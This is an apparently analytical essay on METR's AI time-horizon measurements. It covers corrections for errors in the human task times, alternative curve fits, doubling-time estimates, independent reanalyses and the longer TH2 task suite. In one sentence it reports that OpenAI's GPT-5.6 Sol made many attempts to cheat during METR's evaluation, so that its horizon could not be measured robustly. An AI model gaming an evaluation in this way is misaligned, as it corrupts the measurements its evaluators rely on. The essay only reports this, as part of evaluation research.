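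| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: local research | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: training a chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: writing competition code in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

On four eight-hour research problems, the average success rate rose from 25% to about 97% within one model generation. Simple checks by METR found no evidence that memorisation caused the jump, and Anthropic denies that it did. RE-Bench problems involve making something run faster or score higher, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work elsewhere too.

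If the skill is real, 7 hours 11 minutes is an estimate for a suite with less optimisation in it, rather than a correction of the 12-hour estimate. METR's definition of a time horizon doesn't specify how much of the suite should consist of optimisation problems, and for this model that share matters more than the regularisation mistake did.

### Errors in the human times

METR knows least about the lengths of its longest tasks. It uses a statistical model in which errors in task length follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for one baseline, 0.78/√n for the average of n baselines, and 1.05 for an estimate. From this model, METR finds that 80% of estimates fall within about a factor of four of the true length.

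At the long end of the suite, these errors tend to make the recorded times too high. Suppose that the recorded times follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on one hour, with 95% of them between two minutes and 30 hours. If every time is an expert's estimate, a task recorded at 16 hours will typically take about 5.8 hours, because there are many more medium-length tasks that an expert could overestimate than very long ones that an expert could underestimate. If every time instead comes from four successful baselines, the task will typically take 13.9 hours. Most of the long tasks in TH1.1 have estimates and no baselines.

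Such overestimates lengthen a strong agent's 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon tends to come out too short, because hard tasks with underestimated times are counted as easy ones, and the agent's failures on them flatten the curve.

METR's simplest check was the eight-hour cap on task lengths, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, which is possible only if the curve predicts more than 50% success on the longest remaining tasks. METR takes this as a sign that the high estimates are not caused by long tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated. But the cap does not correct errors in the estimated lengths of shorter tasks.

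The other check uses a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove unknown errors from the human times, but it is easy to add more of them and watch what happens. METR took the recorded times and multiplied each by a random factor. It set the variance of the added noise at λ times the variance already there, created 200 altered datasets for each value of λ, and refitted the horizon every time. It left the SWAA times alone, because people had done those tasks under a different set-up and they hardly affect strong models. It then fitted the relationship

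horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(bλ).

The data contain twice the original noise variance at λ = 1 and would contain none at λ = −1, so the estimated horizon without noise is the observed horizon times exp(−b).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. Doubling the noise variance made the horizon about 1.56 times as long on average, and SIMEX assumes that removing the noise would shrink it by the same factor. Across the middle 95% of simulated datasets, the effect of doubling the noise variance ranged from no change to a 150% increase. This corresponds to a reduction of between 0% and 60%, the range that METR says it cannot rule out.

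METR combined SIMEX with several of the other curves. The uncorrected figures below follow from the percentage changes METR reports, and all horizons are in hours.

| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks, uncorrected | Private tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
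| Logistic with shared steepness | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

On the full suite, the estimates from the four curves differ by a factor of 1.4 before the correction and less than 1.2 after it. The shared-steepness curve hardly changes, probably because extra noise in the long tasks cannot flatten one model's curve alone. So two quite different methods, one that uses the steepness from other models and one that tries to remove the noise, both put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon closer to eight hours than 12.

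SIMEX is an unreliable basis for anything more precise. The correction depends on an exponential relationship continuing into a range where METR cannot have any data, and on errors being independent from task to task. METR warns readers not to anchor on the numbers. When it tried the method with a curve fitted without assuming a formula, the curve never reached 50% for some of the altered datasets, so there was no horizon to correct.

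The plausible corrections also don't all change horizon estimates in the same direction. METR did not account for tasks that some of its baseliners failed, and ErnestScribbler later found that accounting for them raises horizons.

### What the corrections do to the slope

Correcting for noise in the human times with SIMEX lowered the 50% horizons of the newest models but had little effect on those of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The regularisation fix, the eight-hour cap and the alternative curves also lowered the newest horizons more than older ones. Together, these changes make the trend line less steep, especially when it is fitted over a short period.

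The next table keeps the earlier model's horizon fixed and changes only Claude Opus 4.6's. It uses the TH1.1 horizons from January for the first two models and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Starting model | Days to Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time if its horizon is 12 hours | Doubling time if its horizon is 7.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 822 | 108 days | 118 days |
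| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 346 | 97 days | 118 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 58 days | 120 days |

With a horizon of 12 hours, progress seems faster from later starting points, and by early 2026 the horizon seems to double every two months. With a horizon of 7.6 hours, all three periods give a doubling time of about four months.

The close agreement in the last column is partly luck. Noise in the human times probably inflated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon somewhat too, and if its true value were 15% lower, the last figure would be 86 days instead of 120. Still, the comparison shows that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon provides little evidence about whether growth sped up further in early 2026, because a correction well inside its confidence interval doubles the most recent doubling time. The same correction adds only 10 days to the doubling time measured from November 2023, so there is still evidence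 that growth since then has been faster than the old seven-month trend.

METR concludes in the note that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices. For Claude Opus 4.6, the bootstrap interval, which reflects chance in which tasks are in the suite, spans a factor of more than 12, while changing the curve moves the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. METR also calls human time a very imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

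METR adds that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the interval. That is true of each change separately, but combined changes can move the estimate to the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours. With only private tasks and the noise correction, the four curves give 5.2 to 5.6 hours. An unlucky choice of tasks could have made the horizon too long or too short, but most of METR's modelling changes make it shorter. There was therefore good reason to put a single best guess for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 below 12 hours, even though the interval extended to 66.

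### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

METR added two more models in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested during a limited period in March. Alongside the new point, METR put a notice on its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* quotes METR's explanation that estimates in that range are unstable because only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR said the suite could still show that a model was far better than the best publicly known ones, but could not support precise comparisons between models at this level or extrapolation from them.

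Oddly, the interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Its upper end is 6.5 times its lower end, compared with more than 12 times for the older model. This does not make it the better measurement, because the bootstrap only resamples tasks already in the suite. A steeper curve could narrow the interval without any more tasks above 16 hours. The suite has no 40-hour tasks, so the bootstrap cannot show how the model would do on them.

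A value of "at least 16 hours" is also hard to put on a trend line. Plotting it as exactly 16 hours could make growth look too slow, and so could leaving the model out, since that excludes the strongest models. Using the fitted curve's estimate avoids this problem but relies on the part of the curve supported by the fewest tasks.

Scores on other benchmarks can partly make up for the shortage of long tasks. A month before METR published its result for Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the model's overall benchmark scores to predict a horizon of 16 hours. Donahue had compared such scores with METR's horizons for 19 models, and the fit was very close for the 14 reasoning models among them (R² = 0.977). METR's result is compatible with the prediction, but also with any longer horizon. Errors in METR's earlier estimates would also affect the prediction.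 The fit included METR's 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, so if that figure is too high, the prediction for Mythos Preview probably is too.

Adding longer tasks would solve the problem directly, but slowly. METR pays its baseliners at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off work to do it.

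The chart also no longer reliably included the best models available. After the May update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. It did not attribute these gaps to saturation. A model can also lack a horizon because an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, METR has limited staff, and it publishes an estimate only when it is confident in it.

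In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on whether it counted the model's many attempts to cheat as failures, discarded them or counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

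## 2026: independent reanalyses of METR's data

METR publishes the passes and failures behind its chart, so outside statisticians can reanalyze them. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian did this for the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI models. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. They tested this assumption and found that it fails for tasks that take humans a few minutes.

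### Converting human time into difficulty

They started from the version of METR's curve in which all models share one steepness, because it predicts unseen results better than METR's standard fit:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a model completes a task that takes humans time t. Each model has its own ability, α, and all models share the same β.

Nguyen and Fithian then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f converts a task's human time into its difficulty for AI. They made f a spline, a smooth curve of joined cubic pieces, and required that it never fall. The steeper f is, the more difficulty increases with task length. A model's 50% horizon is the human time at which βf equals α. If f were a straight line, the horizons would be the same as before.

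METR had tried flexible curves in March, but it fitted them to each model separately, and they predicted no better than the curve with one shared steepness. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate fitting was the problem. One model's results provide little evidence about where the curve should bend, much less than the results of 26 models attempting the same tasks.

Their other version of the analysis adds item response theory, which gives every task a difficulty of its own:

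difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect makes all the tasks in a family, such as the crossword tasks, somewhat easier or harder than their length suggests, so METR's square-root weights are no longer needed. The task effect does the same for a single task. If most models fail a ten-minute task that they should pass, the fit raises that task's estimated difficulty instead of lowering every model's estimated ability. The fitting procedure estimates difficulties from the current f, refits f and the abilities to those difficulties, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. To find a horizon, it averages a model's chance of success over the spread of difficulties at each task length.

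### The test on unseen task families

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was real or noise by splitting the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each version to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group.

They scored the predictions in four ways. Two are standard measures of how far the predicted probabilities were from the actual passes and failures. The other two test the horizons directly. For the 50% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and a pass on a longer one carry the same penalty. For the 80% horizon, the failure carries four times the penalty of the pass, since an agent should rarely fail on tasks shorter than its 80% horizon. They computed each score three times, weighting every task equally, weighting every task family equally, and using METR's compromise between the two.

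Both new versions had better average scores than the shared-steepness curve on all 12 measures. That curve had beaten METR's standard fit on 11 of the 12. But the evidence comes from pooling the models. For most individual models, the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero.

Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizon estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis gives little reason to change the most recent points on the chart.

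### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 20-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

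Nguyen and Fithian take METR's human times as given, but errors in those times could flatten f by mixing tasks of different true lengths. Such errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because METR's times are least reliable for its longest tasks, where f is not flat.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of task length adds only a fifth as much difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes as it does elsewhere, and that β in METR's formula is 0.8 outside that range. Compare two models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes. On four-minute tasks, the weaker model succeeds 50% of the time and the stronger one 55%. If their horizons were instead one hour and 3 hours 45 minutes, the same ratio, the stronger model would succeed on 74% of one-hour tasks.

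Now suppose that ability rises at a constant rate, fast enough to double the horizon every six months outside the flat stretch.

| Horizon | Doublings | Time taken | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds to 2 minutes | 2.0 | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| 2 to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 4.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2.0 | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| Whole range | 7.9 | 28.7 months | 3.6 months |

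The horizon would grow in a sudden burst and then more slowly, even though the models improved steadily throughout. A trend measured across the whole range would have a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would be a poor guide to growth after the burst.

The flat stretch affects METR's published horizons less than the table suggests, although the best models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025 and it could help explain the rapid growth of 2024. METR's logistic curve cannot bend to follow the flat stretch, and its position depends on a model's results on tasks of every length. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability, α, on a suitable scale next to METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons, which do allow for the flat stretch, were visibly further from METR's.

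If the logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, that R² implies a typical gap of about 0.2 doublings, or 14%, between a model's rescaled ability and its METR horizon. With gaps that small, any burst in METR's horizons should mostly appear in the abilities too. The flat stretch therefore probably explains less of the 2024 speed-up than the shape of f alone would suggest.

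If f really is flat there, METR's figures for the GPT-4 era are good measures of ability on the suite but poor estimates of the task length at which those models succeeded half the time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that such numbers should not be called time horizons, though they still consider them valuable. The match is also somewhat coincidental, since it depends on the flat stretch covering a small part of the suite and would not have held if f were more crooked.

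### What repeated attempts reveal

Nguyen and Fithian also checked how often a model's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same result. Eight independent attempts would all agree only 17% of the time if each had an 80% chance of success, and less than 1% of the time if each had a 50% chance. Many tasks are so easy or so hard for a given model that its attempts should nearly always agree. Across all models and tasks, the shared-steepness curve implies that about 60% of the sets of attempts should be unanimous, but 83% are.

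So agreement between attempts, which METR had noticed in GPT-5's results, is common across models. If the correlation between attempts at a task is ρ, then n attempts are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In one of its March variants, METR set ρ to 0.1, which makes eight attempts worth 4.7 independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth only 1.8. Nguyen and Fithian estimated ρ from the data.

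### Carrying the errors in human times through to the trend

The spline depends on METR's human times being roughly right. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. If the errors in human times are independent of the other errors, their variances add, so the uncertainty in human times adds about 30% to the variance (1.14² ≈ 1.3). Its standard deviation is then roughly half that of the uncertainty METR already counts. That fits METR's view that the choice of tasks matters more.

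Counting failed human attempts had a larger effect, raising horizons by 28% to 47%. Failed attempts help estimate a task's length because someone who gives up after six hours would presumably have needed longer than that to finish. The size of the correction depends on why people stopped, since someone who quit out of boredom after ten minutes reveals much less about the task's length than someone who got stuck after six hours.

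This correction mostly raises the level of the trend. Even if the 28% applied to the oldest model and the 47% to the newest, the gap would grow by only 0.2 doublings. On TH1.1, the horizon grew by 5.9 doublings from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the doubling time between them would fall by about 3%. That is well within the 10% that ErnestScribbler found across all variations.

ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to test for one remaining bias, that more skilled people may have done the harder tasks. If the people who did 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did one-minute tasks, and speed rose steadily with task length in between, the range from one minute to 16 hours would span 10.9 doublings for people of constant skill, rather than the 9.9 in the recorded times. A measured doubling time of four months would then correspond to a true one of 3.6 months. This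 correction would make recent growth look faster, while most of METR's own corrections in March made it look slower.

### Why new tasks moved the slope more than new times

ErnestScribbler's stable doubling time and the drop METR reported in January come from different experiments. ErnestScribbler changed the human times and kept the tasks, so every model still passed and failed the same ones. METR replaced or revised many of the tasks, which also changed what the models passed, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or by about a fifth.

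The November 2023 GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 640 days apart, which is 3.9 doublings at a doubling time of 165 days and 4.9 at 131 days. Human times alone could produce that difference only if the times of the tasks that determine GPT-5's horizon changed by a factor of two relative to those that determine GPT-4's. Independent errors are unlikely to do this, because they largely average out. METR's standard deviation of 0.78 for a single baseline falls to 0.14, or about 15%, when averaged over 30 tasks.

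New tasks can differ in difficulty as well as in human time. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, an error in a human time moves a task along the horizontal axis of f, while a new task also adds its own family and task effects. Those effects can change the trend's slope even if every human time is exact, and they need not cancel out, because METR did not choose the new tasks at random. In its TH1.1 announcement, METR called the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

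The figure of less than 10% is therefore a good measure of how much uncertainty in human completion times affects the doubling time within one task suite. It understates the overall margin of error for the doubling time because it leaves out the choice of tasks.

### A different definition of the horizon

The doubling time is even more sensitive to the definition of a horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also fits a logistic curve to the human attempts, since people too fail more often on longer tasks. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than the human baseliners, which is where the two curves cross. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

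The same data can give such different answers if the model and human curves have similar slopes, because the point where they cross then moves a long way when either curve shifts slightly. Suppose every model's curve has steepness β and the human curve has a lower steepness, b. Each time the 50% horizon doubles, the crossing point moves by β/(β − b) doublings. The ratio of 6.8 to 1.9 is about 3.6, which requires b to be 72% of β.

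The crossing point is worth knowing, because an employer choosing between a person and an AI cares which is more reliable. But it depends heavily on the human failure rate, which boredom and METR's pay scheme raised. More persistent people would move the crossing point considerably, even if the AI models stayed the same. The 1.9-month figure is therefore weak evidence that METR's doubling time is too long.

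### Whether capability has a natural scale

One critic Nguyen and Fithian cite argues that no chart can show how fast AI capability is growing, because capability has no natural unit. An increase of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any starting temperature. A test, however, can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because nobody knows whether an increase from 40% to 50% is as large an improvement as one from 80% to 90%.

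Time horizons may share this problem, even though an hour is a fixed unit. The critic points out that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises almost in step with the share of tasks that a model passes, at about six percentage points per doubling. This rate follows from the design of the suite. The times humans take on its tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings, and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling covers about 6% of the tasks. The same progress therefore appears as linear growth in test scores and exponential growth in hours.

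The critic suggests that this reflects how people work. Studies of test-taking often find that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the question, and that a more able person is faster by a constant factor. If so, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons. Treating a horizon's length as a direct measure of capability also leads to odd conclusions. After METR's March correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so the gain between these two releases, measured in minutes, was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

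This is a strong objection to saying that AI becomes twice as capable every four months. It is a much weaker objection to the doubling time itself, which describes task lengths. Capability grows steadily if measured by the logarithm of the horizon and exponentially if measured in hours, but either way the horizon went from one hour to two in four months. Forecasting when AI will complete a month-long task requires only the horizon in hours.

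The objection is stronger when it concerns whose hours are measured. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's code. If the maintainers were 5 times as fast on one-minute tasks and 18 times as fast on 16-hour ones, the 9.9 doublings between those lengths would shrink to 8.1 in maintainers' hours, and a doubling time of four months would become 4.9 months. The doubling time therefore depends on whom METR timed, though even this large difference leaves it well below seven months.

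The same critic also questions the evidence for a speed-up in 2024, including Epoch AI's capabilities index, which showed one too and seemed to confirm METR's trend. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models, and by the critic's count, benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. That could make the index bend upwards. METR's suite could have a similar problem where its very short SWAA tasks give way to the longer HCAST tasks, if the longer tasks separate models more sharply.

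This is a serious possibility for the index, and it makes the agreement between the two measures less reassuring. But it doesn't fit the timing of METR's trend well. The longest SWAA tasks take 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in March 2023. Horizons then barely grew for 14 months before growing quickly. A change in the type of task at 30 seconds might make growth before 2023 look too slow, but it cannot easily explain this later pattern among models that had already passed that point.

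Beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 has no tasks, the shape of f is unknown. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the roughly straight line should continue for longer tasks. If f is flat there, a modest gain in ability could raise the horizon from days to weeks. If it is steep, the doubling time could lengthen even while models keep improving at the same rate.

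## November 2026: longer tasks and a new estimate

The longest task in TH1.1 takes just under 30 hours, and METR had warned since May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that adds the much longer TH2 tasks, the longest of which METR estimates would take a person about 200 hours. METR now estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, and projects the trend forward to July 2027.

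Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Read as a 50% horizon, that is roughly 40 hours, longer than any task in TH1.1. The update's most important fix is that METR now has tasks longer than that, so failures on them can put an upper limit on the estimate.

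### What the interval allows

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. The table compares the new estimate with two earlier ones.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, fast end of the interval | 2.1 months | 5.7 | 52-fold |
| New, central | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| New, slow end of the interval | 4.9 months | 2.4 | 5.5-fold |
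| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 2.8 | 6.9-fold |
| Six-year trend | 6.4 months | 1.9 | 3.6-fold |

Projected one year ahead, the two ends of the new interval give time horizons that differ by almost a factor of ten. The interval is also wider than the one METR gave in January for the trend since 2023, which ran from 3.5 to 5.3 months. Longer tasks have therefore not made the estimate of the doubling time more precise, though the interval's width also depends on which models the trend line includes.

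The new estimate strengthens the case that growth is faster than it used to be, but it is not good evidence of a further speed-up. The new doubling time of about 110 days lies between the two recent figures METR gave for TH1.1 (131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024), and both figures are inside the new interval. The six-year average is well outside it.

The interval does not show whether growth sped up again after late 2025. METR's main figure for Anthropic implies a doubling time of 57 days (1.9 months), just below the interval, while the figure that includes other companies' models implies 81 days (2.7 months), well inside it. Even if growth did speed up that recently, a line fitted to a longer period would show only part of the change.

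The interval is skewed towards faster growth, extending 2.4 doublings a year above the central estimate but only 0.9 below it. The intervals for individual models were skewed the same way near the end of TH1, and this may be happening again at greater lengths.

### Why so few of the new tasks have baselines

METR staff report formal baselines for only three of the new tasks. They recruited experts at $200 to $350 an hour, at least four times the $50 minimum that METR paid its earlier baseliners.

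At those rates, one attempt at a 200-hour task costs $40,000 to $70,000. METR uses only successful attempts, so if half the experts succeed, four usable baselines for a single task take about eight attempts and cost $320,000 to $560,000. All the baselines for TH1 took 2,529 hours in total, about as long as a dozen attempts at a 200-hour task.

Besides the expense, it is hard to find people, because two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work and people with the right skills usually have jobs. Longer projects also tend to need narrower expertise, so fewer people qualify. Paying someone who stops after three weeks costs almost as much as paying someone who finishes, but their attempt shows only that the task probably takes longer than that.

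According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are expert estimates. For a task listed at 200 hours, METR's error model from March gives an 80% range of roughly 50 to 770 hours. METR derived that model from much shorter tasks, so it may not hold for projects lasting weeks.

An estimator also has to decide how well the person doing the task knows the project. METR's baseliners are new to each project, but after a month of work a newcomer knows it well. An expert who imagines an experienced colleague will give a shorter time than one who imagines a contractor with no knowledge of the project.

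### What three baselines can check

The baselines are METR's most direct check for an error that affects all the long tasks in the same direction, but there are so few baselines that METR can detect only a large error this way.

METR's error model gives a rough idea of how large a shared error would have to be to stand out clearly from chance. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 1.05 for an estimate and 0.78 for a single baseline, so their difference has a standard deviation of √(1.05² + 0.78²), or 1.31. Averaging over three tasks with one baseline each reduces that to 0.76. The shared error would therefore have to exceed a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.76), or about 4.4. Repeating the three tasks with many more people would lower the threshold only to 3.3, because there would still be just three estimates to check.

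An undetected error of that size could change the doubling time considerably. Suppose the horizon rose from one hour to 40 hours in 19 months, a doubling time of 3.6 months. Suppose also that METR's human times are right for one-hour tasks but wrong for tasks it lists at 40 hours.

| True human time of a "40-hour" task | Doublings from one hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3.3 | 5.8 months |
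| 20 hours | 4.3 | 4.4 months |
| 40 hours | 5.3 | 3.6 months |
| 80 hours | 6.3 | 3.0 months |
| 160 hours | 7.3 | 2.6 months |

A twofold error leaves the doubling time within METR's interval. A fourfold overestimate changes it to 5.8 months, which is outside the interval and most of the way back to the six-year average. If METR calculated the interval with the same kind of bootstrap as before, the interval does not account for this error.

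People often underestimate how long large projects will take, so the true times may be longer than those listed, and the true growth faster. But as in TH1.1, many of the longest listed times are probably too long by chance.

Adding longer tasks reduces this second problem for 16-hour tasks, because they are no longer near the top of the range. Suppose again that all the listed times are expert estimates and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If 95% of them fall between two minutes and 30 hours, a task listed at 16 hours typically takes 5.8 hours. If the range is instead 18 seconds to 200 hours, it typically takes 10.5 hours. But a task listed at 200 hours then typically takes only about 90 hours, so the problem has moved to the longest tasks in the expanded suite, which METR will soon need for measuring models.

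It may need to do so within months. METR's warning about TH1.1 began at 16 hours, slightly more than half the length of the longest task. The same proportion of 200 hours is about 107 hours, 1.4 doublings above a 40-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best models would reach 107 hours in about five months, or in three or seven months at the two ends of METR's interval.

### Cheaper and costlier tasks

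METR also compared cheaper and more expensive tasks of the same length. Agents do somewhat worse on the more expensive ones, but their time horizons double at a similar rate on both.

The similar doubling times on cheap and expensive tasks suggest that a task's cost mainly affects the level of the time horizon, not the slope of the trend. METR's original comparison of messier and tidier tasks gave much the same result. If agents had improved quickly on cheap tasks and slowly on expensive ones, the 3.6-month figure would mostly describe the cheap ones.

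A difference in level can still affect the slope if the mix of tasks changes with length. Suppose horizons are 30% shorter on costly tasks, and nearly all the long tasks are costly while nearly all the short ones are cheap. The newest models' horizons would then be 30% too short relative to those of older models. Correcting for this would shorten a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 3.3. A large shared error in the human times would have a much larger effect.

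The comparison cannot reveal such an error, because both groups of tasks rely mostly on estimates. If experts overestimated every long task by the same factor, the two doubling times would still agree.

### Tasks that need judgment

The update also includes work that a program cannot easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged that none would be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

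The newest models do better on the evaluation-design work. METR rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". These ratings cannot give a doubling time, because nobody knows how many hours of human work separate one rating from the next.

A small sample also limits the negative result. If a model produced a useful design a quarter of the time and METR judged ten of its designs, all ten would fail in about one in 18 such tests. Faisal notes that the suite has few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

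Models may do worse here because training works best when a computer can check the answer, and it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right. Epoch AI doubted whether progress had sped up outside programming and mathematics for the same reason.

METR had already seen signs of this difference. In follow-up work cited on its estimates page, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. In other follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends across several fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

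A 40-hour horizon on TH2 is therefore weak evidence of how long a task models can handle in a field the suite doesn't cover. Adding a few judgment tasks makes this limitation easier to see, but the doubling time still describes progress on work with a measurable human completion time and a clear pass mark.

### OpenAI's figures from real work

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published data in *Research acceleration* (2026) on how its agents perform at the company. The agents did worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the tidier tasks in METR's original suite.

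Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Results depended heavily on the kind of work, even within this one company. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The odds of success were about 11 times as high for the checks. If both kinds of work took people equally long, and the success curve had a steepness of 0.65, that gap would correspond to a 40-fold difference in horizon.

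A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks puts the 50% horizon a little below the middle of that range. METR's 40-hour horizon is about 18 times as long as a horizon of 2.2 hours, a difference of just over four doublings. At METR's new rate, performance on OpenAI's own work would be about 15 months behind performance on METR's tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam (2026), argues that the gap is even larger at 80% reliability. According to Faisal, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam compares these with horizons predicted from the same models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

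A logistic curve that passes through 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at 2 hours 50 minutes has a steepness of 0.65 and crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. OpenAI's data are therefore reasonably consistent if the two figures describe the same agents and work.

Some of the 33-fold gap could come from the organisations counting different people's hours. If OpenAI counts the hours of its own researchers, who know their code, a newcomer might need several times as long for the same tasks. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing the 33-fold gap by that factor would leave a gap of about two to seven times. The factor is rough, but it is large enough to make a direct comparison misleading.

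Real work includes requests that nobody could complete as written, and these could also contribute to the gap. Naam addresses this objection in an addendum. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent must pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a steepness of 0.65, its 80% horizon falls by about two thirds and its 50% horizon by only 29%. If one task in five is impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon. The comparison at 50% is therefore safer, and it still shows a large gap.

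Naam's most striking comparison is less convincing. He estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. METR did not measure this horizon. With a steepness of 1, Naam's estimate would require a 50% horizon of about 107 hours, more than twice the 40-hour working week reported for recent models. Starting from 40 hours, a steepness between 0.6 and 1 gives an 80% horizon of four to ten hours, or 20 to 50 times OpenAI's figure.

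None of these ratios alone affects the doubling time, but Naam also claims the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend or the forecast in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that predicts very rapid progress. Faisal reports that the gap with AI 2027 has roughly tripled since June.

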